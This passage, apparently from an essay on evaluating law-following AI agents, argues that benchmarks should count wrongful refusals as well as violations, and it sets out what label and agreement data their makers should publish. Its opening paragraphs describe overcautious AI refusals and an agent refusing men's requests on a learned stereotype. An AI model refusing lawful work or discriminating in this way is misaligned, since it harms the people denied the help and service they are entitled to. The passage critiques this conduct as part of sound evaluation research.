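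Caution also has drawbacks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. They also note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Kolt and colleagues mention a self-driving car that won't exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. A benchmark that counts only violations would give full marks to an agent that refused every request, so it should also report how often the agent refuses lawful ones.

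Sometimes every option carries legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuses some requests from men that it would accept from women. Refusing would avoid one legal risk, but it might be unlawful discrimination. An agent faces a similar problem when it may have a duty to disclose a file and may also have a duty to keep it confidential. The cautious reading works best when the law only forbids things and the agent can safely do nothing.

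### What a benchmark should report

Readers can judge a benchmark's ceiling only if its makers publish how they produced the labels. The makers already have most of this information, so publishing it takes little work.

| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every lawyer's label on every case, with a code for each lawyer | A two-to-one split looks like a unanimous answer, and nobody can spot an unusually strict grader |
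| Agreement, with its margin of error | Two lawyers who agree on 16 of 20 cases seem to agree 80% of the time, though the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92% |
| How often the lawyers flag lawful conduct | Readers mistake false alarms for violations |
| Separate scores for clear and contested cases | Lucky guesses on contested cases hide failures on clear ones |
| How the makers settled disputes, and the scores under other methods | One senior lawyer's opinion can decide which system comes first |
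| Who the lawyers were, what they could consult and when they did the work | The opinions of a few people at one time pass for the law |
| How the makers chose the cases | An easy test passes for a demanding one |

Dataset makers who discard the individual labels, as Braun found they normally do, can't recover most of the other information later. Marino and colleagues kept their individual labels and disclosed that the human graders could consult outside sources, while the AI models saw only the materials supplied. A model may therefore have disagreed with the experts only because it lacked something they had looked up.

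Separate scores for clear and contested cases would probably change readers' conclusions most. On a benchmark of 60 clear cases and 40 on which lawyers divide evenly, one system might get all 60 clear cases right and match 20 of the contested labels. Another might get 54 of the clear cases right but happen to match 26 of the contested labels. Both score 80%, although the second system made six plain mistakes. On the contested cases, the benchmark's makers could instead compare each system's answers with the spread of the lawyers' labels.

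Guha and colleagues give a medical example of how an average can mislead. An AI system that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.77 on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a missed diagnosis was most dangerous. A compliance score could mislead in the same way if an agent did well on minor rules and badly on serious ones, so it makes sense to also report results for each law.

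The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of graders. According to Guha and colleagues, an academic study found that a Thomson Reuters legal research tool gave fabricated or false answers to 33% of the study's questions, while the company's own tests put the figure at 10%. Because only the academics had published their questions, nobody could tell whether the company's were easier.

If the makers of a benchmark publish everything, developers can train their systems on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The makers would then have to write new cases and pay lawyers to label them for each round of testing. Lichkovski and colleagues released a sample of their test cases and kept the rest private. The makers of a lawyer-graded benchmark could likewise release only a sample of the labels and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. They could still publish the agreement figures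 and the description of the graders in full, since neither would help a developer cheat.
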